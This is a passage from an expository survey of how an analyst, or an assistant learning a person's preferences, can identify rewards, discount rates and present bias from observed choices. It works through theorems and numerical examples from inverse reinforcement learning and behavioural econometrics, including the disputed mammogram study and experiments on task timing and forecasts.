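The two theorems reach these conclusions under different conditions. Theorem 8 requires only that D₁ and D₂ differ at some delay that can occur in an environment with the given number of states. For the result about exponential discounting, D₁ must not be exponential. However, the theorem guarantees the problem only in some environment, which the proof constructs. Theorem 9 covers every environment of limited length in which the choice of action affects the chance of reaching some later state before the task ends. Skalse and Abate point out that nearly all environments meet this condition.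 But the theorem requires the discount functions to differ at a delay of one step, meaning D₁(1) ≠ D₂(1), or D₁(1) ≠ γ for the result about exponential discounting.

A simple choice illustrates Theorem 9. A person can exit, which is worth 0, or take an action that gives one reward now and another at the next step. The person weights the second reward by 1/2. If the rewards are −1 and 4, the action is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1. If they are 3 and −4, it is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1. With α = 1, the person takes the action 73 percent of the time in both cases.

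With γ = 0.9, however, the first pair is worth −1 + 3.6 = 2.6 and the second 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so it is best to take the action in the first case and exit in the second. An assistant that used this discount factor would need to know whether the action was an investment or an indulgence, and the person's choices don't reveal which it was. The shift used in the proof turns the first pair into the second. Here it adds 4 to the reward for entering a state and subtracts 4/D₁(1) = 8 from the reward for leaving it.

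Theorem 9 applies whenever the demonstrator is a naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter and the assistant doesn't discount, because 1/(1 + k) is below 1 for any positive k. It also applies if the demonstrator discounts quasi-hyperbolically and the assistant removes only the present bias, because that changes the next step's weight from βδ to δ. It doesn't apply if the demonstrator has a short horizon of one step or more and the assistant doesn't discount, because both give the next step a weight of 1. Theorem 8 covers that case, because their weights differ beyond the horizon.

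The problem can arise even when the person and the assistant give the next step the same weight. In one example, a path has three rewards, and the person can exit at the first or second step. Exiting is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The assistant discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5, so its weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Rewards on the path | Person's value of starting | Person's value of continuing at the second step | Assistant's value of starting |
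|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, 0, 2 | 0.067 | 1 | −0.1 |
| −0.433, 1, 0 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.067 |

Naive and sophisticated planners behave the same way under both sets of rewards. With α = 1, they start 52 percent of the time and, once they have started, continue 73 percent of the time. But the assistant would rather exit at once under the first set and start under the second. The reward of 2 is worth 0.67 to the person at the start and 0.5 to the assistant, and this difference is enough to change the best choice.

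Skalse and Abate prove Theorem 8 with an environment in which the planner chooses only once, between leaving and following a long path. Their shift adds c to the reward for leaving and c/D₁(t) to a reward t steps along the path. The example with three rewards allows a second choice, and the ambiguity remains even though the analyst observes both choices.

### What an assistant can do with the learned rewards

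An assistant that keeps the person's discount function and way of planning can use any reward function in the identified set, because all of these functions lead to the same choices. But in the gym example, this assistant would advise someone with a membership to go home. One might prefer an assistant that judges plans by their total undiscounted reward. The gym example suggested that a hyperbolic discounter who judges plans far enough in advance also prefers the one with the higher total, and Skalse and Abate prove this in general.

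The assistant can't tell from the learned rewards which plan has the highest total, though. Under the original gym rewards, the best plan is to buy a membership and exercise, with a total of 13. Under the rewards that produce the same behaviour in a naive planner, it is to buy a membership and go home, with a total of 1. Under the corresponding rewards for a sophisticated planner, it is to go home without buying. If the person is naive, even an analyst with the right model can't rule out that they simply like memberships, as the analyst with the wrong model concluded earlier.

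The assistant might instead keep the person's discount function and help them carry out the plan they preferred at the start, in effect replacing a naive planner with a resolute one. Theorems 8 and 9 don't cover this case, because the discount function stays the same, but the gym example shows that the ambiguity still matters. Under the original rewards, a resolute planner buys a membership and exercises. Under the alternative rewards for a naive planner, buying and exercising is worth 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 at the start, while buying and going home is worth 1. The assistant would therefore help the person exercise under the original rewards but not under the alternative ones.

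A Bayesian analyst faces the same ambiguity, because all the reward functions in the identified set give the data the same likelihood. If the analyst initially considers (−1, 4) and (3, −4) equally plausible, the two will still be equally plausible after a million observations. An algorithm that reports a single reward function must choose between them on some basis other than the data, such as which has smaller rewards.

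Prior knowledge can still make the rewards useful, especially if the two discount functions are similar. In the example with two rewards, let x be the reward at the next step. The immediate reward must then be 1 − x/2, so the action is worth 1 + (γ − 0.5)x to the assistant. Exiting is better if x is below −2.5 when γ = 0.9, but only if x is below −20 when γ = 0.55. Suppose the analyst knows that every reward is between −5 and 5. With γ = 0.55, the action is worth between 0.75 and 1.25, so the assistant can safely recommend it. With γ = 0.9, it could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

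### Limits of the results

Theorems 8 and 9 state that misleading reward functions exist, not that they are likely. They also assume that the analyst knows nothing about the rewards beforehand. In a task of limited length, an analyst who knows the planning model and the reward of one action in every state can recover the other rewards by working backwards from the end. In the gym example, an analyst who knew both costs and had the right model could infer the exact value of the benefits from how often the person exercises. In the examples with two and three rewards, the analyst knows the value of exiting but not the reward of any action at the last step, which is enough to leave the best choice ambiguous.

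The reference point has to be a fact about the person. An analyst who sets an unknown reward to zero for convenience only selects one member of the identified set. Other assumptions that narrow the set also make the answer more accurate only if they are true. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, studies rewards that may change over time, and one of its assumptions is that they change as few times as possible.

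The results also assume that tasks must end within a fixed number of steps, partly because an endless stream of rewards can have infinite value to a hyperbolic discounter. Skalse and Abate extend some of their results to tasks that are certain to end but have no fixed limit, like the earlier one with the fork and the 29-step road. But the construction of shaped rewards works backward from the last possible step, so it still requires a fixed limit.

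The results also don't directly cover planners who expect their later choices to be noisy, as Evans and colleagues' planners do. The backward construction still works for them, because the value of continuing depends only on later rewards, but the required rewards change. For a sophisticated planner of this kind with α = 1, the first reward in the second row of the three-reward table would have to be −0.478 instead of −0.433.

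Skalse and Abate do not determine the exact ambiguity for resolute planners. How much a resolute planner values an action depends on how long ago the task began, but the reward function cannot depend on time. The analyst therefore can't always find a new reward that compensates for a change at every time the planner might reach a state.

In the example with two rewards, a resolute planner at the start of a task values both (−1, 4) and (3, −4) at 1. If it reaches the same choice one step later, its weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so it values the first pair at −1/2 + 4/3 = 0.83 and the second at 3/2 − 4/3 = 0.17. An analyst who observed the choice at both times would have two equations for the two unknown rewards and could solve for them, getting −1 and 4.

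Theorem 9 therefore fails for resolute planners in some of the environments it is meant to cover. The published proof works through the naive case and treats the other two as analogous, but for a resolute hyperbolic planner the shift cancels only if the choice comes at the start of the task. Theorem 8 doesn't have this problem because its environment has only one choice, at the start.

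## What stays ambiguous when discounting and foresight are unknown too

An analyst who knows how a demonstrator plans still can't determine the rewards exactly. Usually the analyst doesn't know how the demonstrator plans either, and has to infer both the planning and the rewards from the same record of behavior.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. If an analyst assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because some planners produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

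In the gym example, three of the pairs that fit someone who buys a membership and then goes home are:

- a planner that maximises its immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for buying, 1 for then going home, and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises its immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each of those two actions and 0 for anything else
- a planner that buys and goes home whatever its rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything

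Depending on which of these accounts is right, the person likes everything they do, dislikes everything they do, or doesn't care. An assistant would help them in the first case, stop them in the second, and have no reason to act in the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the person's whole policy, so watching for longer can't help. Watching the person in other environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about rewards if the analyst knows that the person plans optimally. Without that knowledge it may not help, because a planner that minimises −R acts exactly like one that maximises R in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one. The possible harm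 is therefore large, since the analyst here can't rule out any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They prove that the three odd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits.

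Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy takes a 1,000-bit program. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer. A few more instructions can define a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does, and a planner that maximises immediate reward. If all the added instructions take 50 bits, this new pair needs at most 1,050 bits. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

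These proofs show that the odd pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, arguing that a realistic account of a person must include a lot of detail about their biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify such differences. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even one person's view can change from one occasion to another.

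The conjecture matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length. If the true pair is thousands of bits longer than the odd ones, its prior probability is negligible. If the lengths differ by only a few dozen bits, one pair is still far more probable under the prior, but which one may depend on the programming language the analyst uses.

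People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone can't supply them. Evans and colleagues' model contains such assumptions, since it allows only planners that try to get what they value and fail in a few specified ways.

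### Any discount factors fit the same choices

Economists also restrict the planner to a narrow family. In their models with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the planner tries to maximise its rewards, which rules out planners that minimise them. The analyst doesn't know the present bias β, the long-run discount factor δ or, if the planner may be naive, the bias β̂ that it expects of its later selves. Even with this restriction, every combination of β and δ fits the choices of a sophisticated planner equally well, as Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

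Their planner has a fixed number of periods and sees random taste shocks before each choice, so its choices follow the softmax rule with α = 1. The analyst knows how actions affect later states and knows the exact probability of every choice. The analyst also sets the reward of one action to zero in every state, which selects one reward function from those that would remain if the planning model were known. By their Theorem 1, for any β and δ there is then exactly one way to fill in the other rewards that reproduces all the choice probabilities. The proof works backwards:

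1. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of choosing an action over the zero-reward action are equal to the action's reward.
2. These rewards determine how much it is worth to reach each state in the last period.
3. One period earlier, the log-odds are equal to the action's reward plus βδ times the difference it makes to the expected value of the last period. The analyst knows the log-odds and the last-period values, and has assumed β and δ, so subtraction gives the reward.
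4. The analyst calculates what it is worth to reach each state in this period, and repeats the procedure for earlier periods.

The subtraction in step 3 always has an answer, so no choice of β and δ can fail.

A diner decides today whether to travel to a canteen that will serve two dishes tomorrow. Once there, the diner picks the better dish 73.1 percent of the time, so it is worth 1 more than the other, which the analyst sets at 0. As in the earlier canteen example, having this choice is worth log(e + 1), or 1.313, on arrival. Staying at home is worth 0 and leads to nothing. If the diner travels half the time, the log-odds of travelling are 0, so the reward for the trip itself is −1.313βδ. A diner who counts tomorrow in full (βδ = 1) must find the trip quite unpleasant, with a reward of −1.313. If βδ is 0.4, the reward is −0.525, and if βδ is 0, the diner is indifferent to the trip.

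A planner with δ = 0 cares only about its immediate reward, like the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd planners. The economists' restrictions therefore don't rule out that planner and its paired reward, once the pair is adapted to softmax choice.

The analyst also can't infer foresight from choices in a task with a last period. Once they have the later rewards, they can calculate what a planner with any β̂ would expect its later selves to do, even if that expectation is wrong, and then subtract as before. The same choices therefore fit a naive planner, a sophisticated planner and a planner with no present bias, each with its own rewards.

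### Variables that affect only the future

To learn β and δ, the analyst must know something about the rewards in advance. Econometricians often use an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable changes what will happen later but not the reward for acting now. People whose present choices respond to such a variable must be giving the future some weight.

Suppose the canteen announces a day ahead whether it will serve both dishes or only the dish worth 0. If the diner travels 50 percent of the time when there will be two dishes and 37 percent when there will be one, the log-odds of travelling differ by 0.525. Tomorrow's value differs by 1.313, so βδ must be 0.525/1.313, or 0.4. The analyst doesn't need to know how unpleasant the trip is, because it has the same effect on both kinds of day.

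In an example from Abbring and colleagues, the price of a rival brand of margarine doesn't change how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today. But today's prices help predict later ones, and if buying a brand makes the household loyal to it, the rival's later price affects how much that loyalty will matter. A household that ignores the future would have no reason to consider the rival's likely later price when choosing between its usual spread and this brand.

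Two periods can reveal only the product βδ, because that is the weight a planner gives to the next period. Separating β from δ requires at least three. From the first period, the planner weights the second by βδ and the third by βδ², so the ratio of the weights is δ. The calculation is more complicated when the planner also has a choice in the second period, since the first self then cares about a decision that a differently motivated later self will make. With g = βδ, the difference in log-odds that an exclusion restriction gives in the first period has the form

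L = Ag + Bgδ + Cg²

The analyst can calculate A, B and C from the choice probabilities and the effects of actions on later states. If an exclusion restriction in the second period has already given g, the only unknown is δ:

δ = (L − Ag − Cg²)/(Bg)

This gives a single answer unless B or g is zero.

In a task with T periods, an exclusion restriction in period t gives a polynomial equation in βδ and δ of degree at most T − t. Two restrictions give two curves, and the possible combinations of β and δ are the points where the curves cross. Bézout's theorem limits the number of crossings to the product of the two degrees, provided that the curves have no stretch in common. In a ten-period task with one restriction in each of the first two periods, the identified set therefore contains at most 9 × 8 = 72 combinations of β and δ, each with its own reward function. The set may be much smaller, and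 if it is empty, the model is wrong.

Abbring and colleagues extend the result to tasks without a last period, where the limit is the square of the number of states. Their margarine model has 120 states, so its limit is 14,400. The model also has 3,400 pairs of states that could provide restrictions, so the analyst would not have to rely on only two.

The argument requires a sophisticated planner. To work out how much the planner values the future, the analyst needs to know what the planner expects to do later. A sophisticated planner's expectations are correct, so the analyst can use the choice probabilities observed in later periods. The analyst can't observe what a partially naive planner mistakenly expects to do, and those expectations depend on the rewards the analyst is trying to find. Abbring and colleagues' method doesn't readily extend to such planners, though they note that Aprajit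 Mahajan and colleagues obtained a result for them in a three-period model with particular restrictions.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, also assumes sophistication, but further assumes that each action has the same reward in every period, which Abbring and colleagues don't need. Under this assumption, a person who chooses differently in the same state as the end approaches must be responding to how much future is left. Tsubota proves that such changes can determine β, δ and the rewards uniquely. Tsubota adds that the method would not recover β̂ if the planner could be partially naive, again because the data don't include what people expect of themselves.

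### Why βδ is easier to estimate than β or δ

In the equation for L, every term except Bgδ depends only on the product βδ. Suppose that A is 1, B is 0.2 and C is −0.1. If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the difference in log-odds is 0.424. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, it is 0.448. For choices that people make about half the time, this gap of 0.024 changes the probability of choosing an action by 0.6 percentage points. An analyst would have to measure behaviour very precisely to distinguish a person with mild present bias who discounts the future steeply from one with strong present bias who discounts it less.

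Abbring and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with three periods, six states, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered β and δ. They then generated 100 data sets, each with the choices of a million people. The estimates were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.4, the true product, so a high estimate of one came with a low estimate of the other. A model that assumed exponential discounting estimated a discount factor of 0.40, which equals that product. They report that β and δ were also hard to separate in the margarine data, but the paper omits those results because the data have not been cleared for release.

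Abbring and colleagues attribute the difficulty of telling present bias from ordinary impatience to the kind of evidence that exclusion restrictions provide. Present bias, unlike ordinary impatience, makes preferences reverse, but an exclusion restriction shows a reversal only indirectly. The analyst can assume no present bias (β = 1), find the discount factor δ that satisfies one restriction, and check whether it also satisfies another. If it doesn't, the mismatch is evidence of present bias, but it may be slight because each restriction reflects a whole sequence of expected choices. They suggest looking for more direct evidence, such as people choosing to restrict their own later options.

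### The dispute over mammograms

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) had already used exclusion restrictions to estimate naivety as well as present bias. Fang and Wang studied why about a quarter of American women in their fifties and early sixties didn't have a recommended mammogram. They used 12,307 observations of 7,021 women, each covering two interviews two years apart. In their model, a mammogram has immediate drawbacks, mostly discomfort and worry, but lowers the risk of death or poor health over the next two years.

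Fang and Wang based one of their exclusion restrictions on whether a woman's mother was still alive, or had died after the age of 70. This helps predict the woman's own health, but they assumed that it doesn't affect how unpleasant the mammogram is. They estimated β at about 0.72 and β̂ at about 0.99. By these estimates, the women gave future benefits about 28 percent less weight because they weren't immediate, and expected almost no such bias next time. A woman could then put off a mammogram while sincerely expecting to have the next one.

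The assumption about mothers is questionable, since a woman whose mother died young might find screening more frightening. But the dispute has been about mathematics. Proposition 2 of the study, as published in the *International Economic Review* in 2015, stated that the restrictions determine the rewards, β, β̂ and δ for almost all data sets the model can generate. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed that this claim is void, meaning it has no implications for whether the data determine the parameters.

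The proof relied on having more equations than unknowns. Abbring and Daljord explain the flaw with a model that has one unknown, a, and predicts that two measurements will both equal a. Almost all pairs of numbers are unequal, and no value of a fits those pairs. Similarly, the theorem that Fang and Wang used implies that no parameters fit almost any conceivable data set. But it implies nothing about the rare exceptions, which include the data sets the model can generate, such as pairs of equal measurements in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't support Fang and Wang's conclusion that only the true parameters, which must fit because they generated the data, could fit it.

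The conclusion happens to be right in this example, because two equal measurements determine a. Abbring and Daljord's other example has two unknowns and three measurements, each equal to the sum of the unknowns. It also has more equations than unknowns, and almost no conceivable data set fits it, but the measurements determine only the sum, not the separate numbers. Counting equations therefore can't distinguish the two cases. If β and δ affected choices only through their product, choice data could likewise determine only the product, not β and δ separately.

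The estimates could still be right even though the proof is void. Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may well be identified, and Abbring and Daljord describe the partially naive case as an open question. Fang and Wang's own simulations offer some support, since their estimates were close to the true parameters on average. But the simulations used a simple linear reward function, and the estimates varied widely in samples of realistic size. The true values were β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.7. With 12,500 observations, about as many as in the mammogram data, the method Fang and Wang used for their study gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.16 for β and 0.12 for β̂. Both are larger than the difference between the two parameters, so even if the model is identified, a sample of this size could easily fail to show whether a person is slightly naive.

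### What the timing of a task reveals

Many people file their taxes or pay their fines at the last minute, which looks like good evidence of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, examine what an analyst can learn from such delays. Their planner must complete a task by a deadline. Each day it learns the payoff, positive or negative, from doing the task that day, and either does the task or waits. The daily payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, which the planner knows and the analyst doesn't. For each day, the analyst knows the exact probability that a planner that hasn't yet done the task will do it that day.

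In this setting, even a planner with no present bias may delay, hoping for a more convenient day. Heidhues and Strack prove that this explanation can never be ruled out. If the daily probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would lead a sophisticated planner to behave in exactly this way. The same is true of a fully naive planner if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for not finishing.

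A two-day task shows how this works. There is no long-run discounting, and a person who fails to finish loses 10 after the second day. The cost of the task on any day is low or medium with probability 1/4 each, and high with probability 1/2.

| Planner | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost | Cost it accepts on day 1 | Cost it accepts on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2 | 9 | 12 | Up to 7.75 | Up to 10 |
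| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | Up to 3.19 | Up to 5 |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | Up to 3.19 | Up to 5 |

On the second day, the planner without present bias does the task if it costs less than 10. On the first day, it expects waiting to cost 2/4 + 9/4 + 10/2 = 7.75, so it does the task only if the cost is low. The biased planners expect waiting to cost 6.375, discount this by half, and also do the task only if the cost is low. All three do the task on the first day a quarter of the time and, if they wait, on the second day half the time, so the analyst can't tell them apart, however many times each faces the task.

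Heidhues and Strack don't prove the result for partially naive planners. Their proof for naive planners uses the fact that better payoffs always make waiting look better to someone who expects to be consistent. This can fail for planners who expect to be biased. In one of their examples, a sophisticated planner with β = 1/8 and δ = 1 has three days to do a pleasant task, worth 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 otherwise. A tax of 0.125 on doing the task raises the value of waiting on the first day from 0.148 to 0.162, because the planner would then wait for a better payoff on the second day instead of accepting the poor one.

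Heidhues and Strack prove that the planner's value of waiting never rises as the deadline approaches, whatever its β and β̂. The probability of finishing therefore never falls, which is the one condition the timing must meet. For the same reason, the planner never wants an earlier deadline. If the task is always unpleasant, a planner who has an extra day and waits on the first day then faces the same problem as a planner without the extra day, but one day later.

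That reasoning requires costs to have the same distribution every day. Suppose a compulsory task costs 0.9 on the first day, 1 on the second and 1.5 on the third, and the planner is sophisticated with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. With a two-day deadline, it does the task on the second day, at a cost that feels like 0.5 from the first day. With a three-day deadline, it would put the task off until the third day, at a cost that feels like 0.75 from the first day, so it prefers the two-day deadline. Heidhues and Strack conclude that students who set themselves early deadlines either expect their costs to change or don't discount quasi-hyperbolically.

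The condition that the probability of finishing rises over time also applies to individuals, and a group's average can violate it even when every member satisfies it. If 40 percent of a group always finish on the first day and the rest always finish on the third, then the share of remaining people who finish is 40 percent on the first day, zero on the second and 100 percent on the third.

### How the assumed costs determine the estimate

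Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack show how much the answer can depend on the shape. Their planner has no present bias and no long-run discounting, and must do a task within five days. The daily payoff is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1. The planner finishes with probability 0.26 on the first day, then 0.30, 0.38, 0.5 and 1. The analyst knows these probabilities exactly, as well as δ and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but has the wrong shape. The best-fitting values of β are:

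| Assumed distribution | If sophisticated | If naive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| Logistic | 0.761 | 0.757 |
| Extreme value | 0.570 | 0.561 |

The true value is 1. Assuming a normal distribution gives such a close fit that an analyst with a realistic amount of data would have no reason to suspect the assumption. The fit is almost the same whether the analyst assumes naivety or sophistication, so the data don't help to choose between them either.

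Softmax choice between doing the task and waiting is equivalent to assuming the logistic distribution, so an analyst who used this standard model here would find a present bias of about 0.76 in someone who has none. Assumptions about the distribution also explain why Tsubota can recover β and δ exactly from changes over time while Heidhues and Strack recover nothing. Both assume that payoffs follow the same pattern in every period, but Tsubota, like Abbring and colleagues, also assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks.

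Knowing the right family of distributions may not be enough. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, people have ten days to pay a parking fine before they incur an extra cost of $5. The inconvenience of paying follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values. The example compares a person with no present bias to a sophisticated person with β = 0.7, and the average and spread of inconvenience differ between them. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than one percentage point on every day. Both are most likely to pay on the final day, with a probability of just over 50 percent.

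Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs is also not enough if the penalty for missing the deadline is unknown. A planner with β = δ = 1 acts at the same time if we add the same amount to every payoff and to the penalty, or multiply them all by the same positive number. An analyst can therefore take any distribution that fits, then shift and rescale it to have whatever mean and variance they believe to be right, without introducing any present bias.

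### Asking what it is worth to continue

Heidhues and Strack suggest also measuring how much the person would pay, at the end of each day, to be rid of the task. For a tax return, this might be the most they would pay someone to file it at once with no further trouble. This amount reveals the value of waiting, which completion times don't reveal.

In the two-day example, the planner without present bias would pay up to 7.75 at the end of the first day and 10 at the end of the second. Suppose the analyst sees these amounts and the completion probabilities, doesn't know the size of the penalty, and considers β = 0.5. The planner would then count future costs at half their size, so the true expected costs would be 15.5 and 20. These are consistent only if the low and medium costs add up to 22. But the planner does the task on the first day only when the cost is below 7.75, and on the second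 only when it is below 10, so the two costs can't add up to more than 17.75. The same calculation rules out every β below 0.62.

More generally, someone who waits because a better day may come has less to gain from waiting as fewer days remain. In the five-day example, the value of waiting falls from 0.48 on the first day to 0.39 on the second, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the fourth. For someone who waits because of present bias, this value falls more slowly. The method doesn't depend on how people discount money, because the person compares a payment today with the value they place today on keeping the task.

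Even so, the analyst needs many such answers. Heidhues and Strack find that five days of data from a planner whose true β is 1 fit any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows that δ is 1 and that the planner is sophisticated. With 20 days, the range is narrow, but an analyst who doesn't know δ still can't rule out a β of 0.84. Heidhues and Strack give exact conditions only for sophisticated planners. They expect that numerical methods could extend the approach to partially naive planners, but the analyst would then also have to work out which costs the planner wrongly expects to accept later.

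## Data that separate values from planning errors

A record of ordinary choices can leave β, δ, β̂ and the rewards all unknown, no matter how long it is. Separating them requires further evidence, such as answers to Heidhues and Strack's question about what someone would pay to be rid of a task. Each other kind of evidence also depends on an assumption, usually that something about the person stays the same between observations.

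### Choosing early and choosing again

The obvious test for present bias is to offer the same choice near and far in time. Columbia University's *Time Preferences* lecture slides describe an experiment in which 60 percent of thirsty subjects chose juice immediately over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 percent chose the smaller amount. These results don't show anyone abandoning a plan, however. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, documented both *static* reversals, in which people make near and distant choices on one occasion and the two conflict, and *dynamic* reversals, in which people decide in advance and later decide differently.

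In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the subjects chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did so when unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people without present bias could also switch like this. Suppose that on the day, people have an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. The healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 more on average, so they choose it in advance, but 80 percent of them switch on the day.

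This explanation is very hard to rule out. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do today, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Strack and Taubinsky prove that the choices then contradict consistent preferences only if someone ranks one option above another in advance and *always* reverses that ranking later, which experimenters rarely see.

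Estimates of β are equally sensitive to what people learn between the two decisions. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, someone plans to divide a job equally between two dates but does an average of only 45 percent of it on the first. Even if the analyst knows that the unpleasantness of work grows with the square of the amount, β could be anything from 0.56 to 1.53, depending on when the person learns how hard the work will be on each date and how the two difficulties are related. Such changes of circumstance seem to be common. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices by Sally Sadoff and colleagues in which stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in who switched to unhealthier food.

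The analyst can avoid the problem by asking for prices. Both in advance and on the day, the person states how much more one option is worth to them than the other, in money that will change hands later. If the value of that money doesn't depend on how they feel on the day, a consistent person's advance price must equal their average price on the day. Suppose someone says in advance that they would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack four times out of five, and $5 to get the healthy one the fifth time. Their average price for the healthy snack on the day is only 20 cents, so chance alone doesn't explain the drop from $1.

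For an unpleasant task, we can calculate β from the prices someone asks to do it now and to do it later. If they ask $10 for an hour of work next week but $12 for an hour of work now, and payment comes much later in both cases, β is 10/12, or 0.83.

Measured present bias also depends on the type of reward. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little time inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more in choices about effort. People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, so their choices between payments may be weak evidence of when they want to enjoy themselves. Uncertainty can also hide present bias. Experimenters often carry out just one of a person's decisions, chosen at random, so an "immediate" task may never happen. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present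 bias when the consequence of a decision was certain.

### Paying to remove a choice

People who pay to restrict their own later options presumably expect to choose badly without the restriction. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence of foresight, though not always of present bias.

Refusing to commit is much weaker evidence of consistency than choosing to commit is of inconsistency, because naive planners also refuse, and planners who foresee most of their bias may too.

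As Strotz suggested, even a fully sophisticated planner may refuse a commitment device in order to keep its options open. Suppose the hyperbolic planner in the gym example could buy a device that forced it to exercise, but faced a 10 percent chance of an injury that would raise the cost of exercising from 16 to 36. The device would make it exercise even when injured, at an average cost of 18, so the plan would be worth −1 − 18/2 + 30/3 = 0 at the start. That is no better than going home, so the planner would pay nothing for the device. An analyst could easily conclude that the planner doesn't value exercise.

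Demand for commitment doesn't have to rise with foresight. In a 2022 experiment, Carrera and colleagues found that making people more aware of their bias can reduce that demand. Strack and Taubinsky also show that adding data on commitment decisions to data on early and late choices doesn't remove the ambiguity that changing circumstances create. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking at commitment, but knew of no one who had formally used it to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

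### Comparing forecasts with choices

Asking people what they expect to do is a more direct way to learn β̂. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. The participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which implies a β of about 0.83. They also predicted how many tasks they would choose when the work was immediate.

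We can infer β̂ from a worker's prediction of what they will ask on the day. The worker who asks $10 for an hour next week and $12 for an hour now expects their later self to have bias β̂, so they predict that they will ask 10/β̂ dollars. They predict $12 if they are sophisticated and $10 if they are naive. A prediction of $10.20 implies a β̂ of 0.98.

Augenblick and Rabin's participants were close to naive. According to the abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* on Rabin's website, they understood 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. If β is 0.83, then β̂ is 0.97 to 0.98.

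In this experiment, payment always came after the work, so Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that people are equally biased about money and effort, and equally aware of both biases. Cerrone and co-authors (2026) dropped this assumption in a three-day online experiment. They made all payments on the third day, when both work and money were therefore immediate. Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and predicted that they would choose 10 percent fewer. For effort, estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88. For money, β was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

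These participants seem to have foreseen much more of their bias than Augenblick and Rabin's did. In a direct comparison, the difference between their predicted and actual choices wasn't statistically significant. When Cerrone and co-authors re-estimated their model with the earlier assumption, β and β̂ were closer together, which made people look more sophisticated. The assumption therefore probably doesn't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little foresight. The length of the experiments or the choice of participants might explain it. Cerrone and co-authors based their main results on 80 of the 138 people who started, after excluding those with incomplete or erratic answers.

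Rewarding people for accurate forecasts encourages them to think carefully, but also gives them a reason to make their predictions come true, so a large reward would act as a commitment device. Cerrone and co-authors therefore offered only 20 pence for a prediction that came close to the actual choice. Forecasts may also be wrong because people misjudge something other than their present bias. Someone who underestimates how tiring the work is will plan and predict more of it than they end up doing, just as a naive planner would. Augenblick and Rabin found evidence of *projection bias*, a tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones.

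### Field data on beliefs, final actions and past choices

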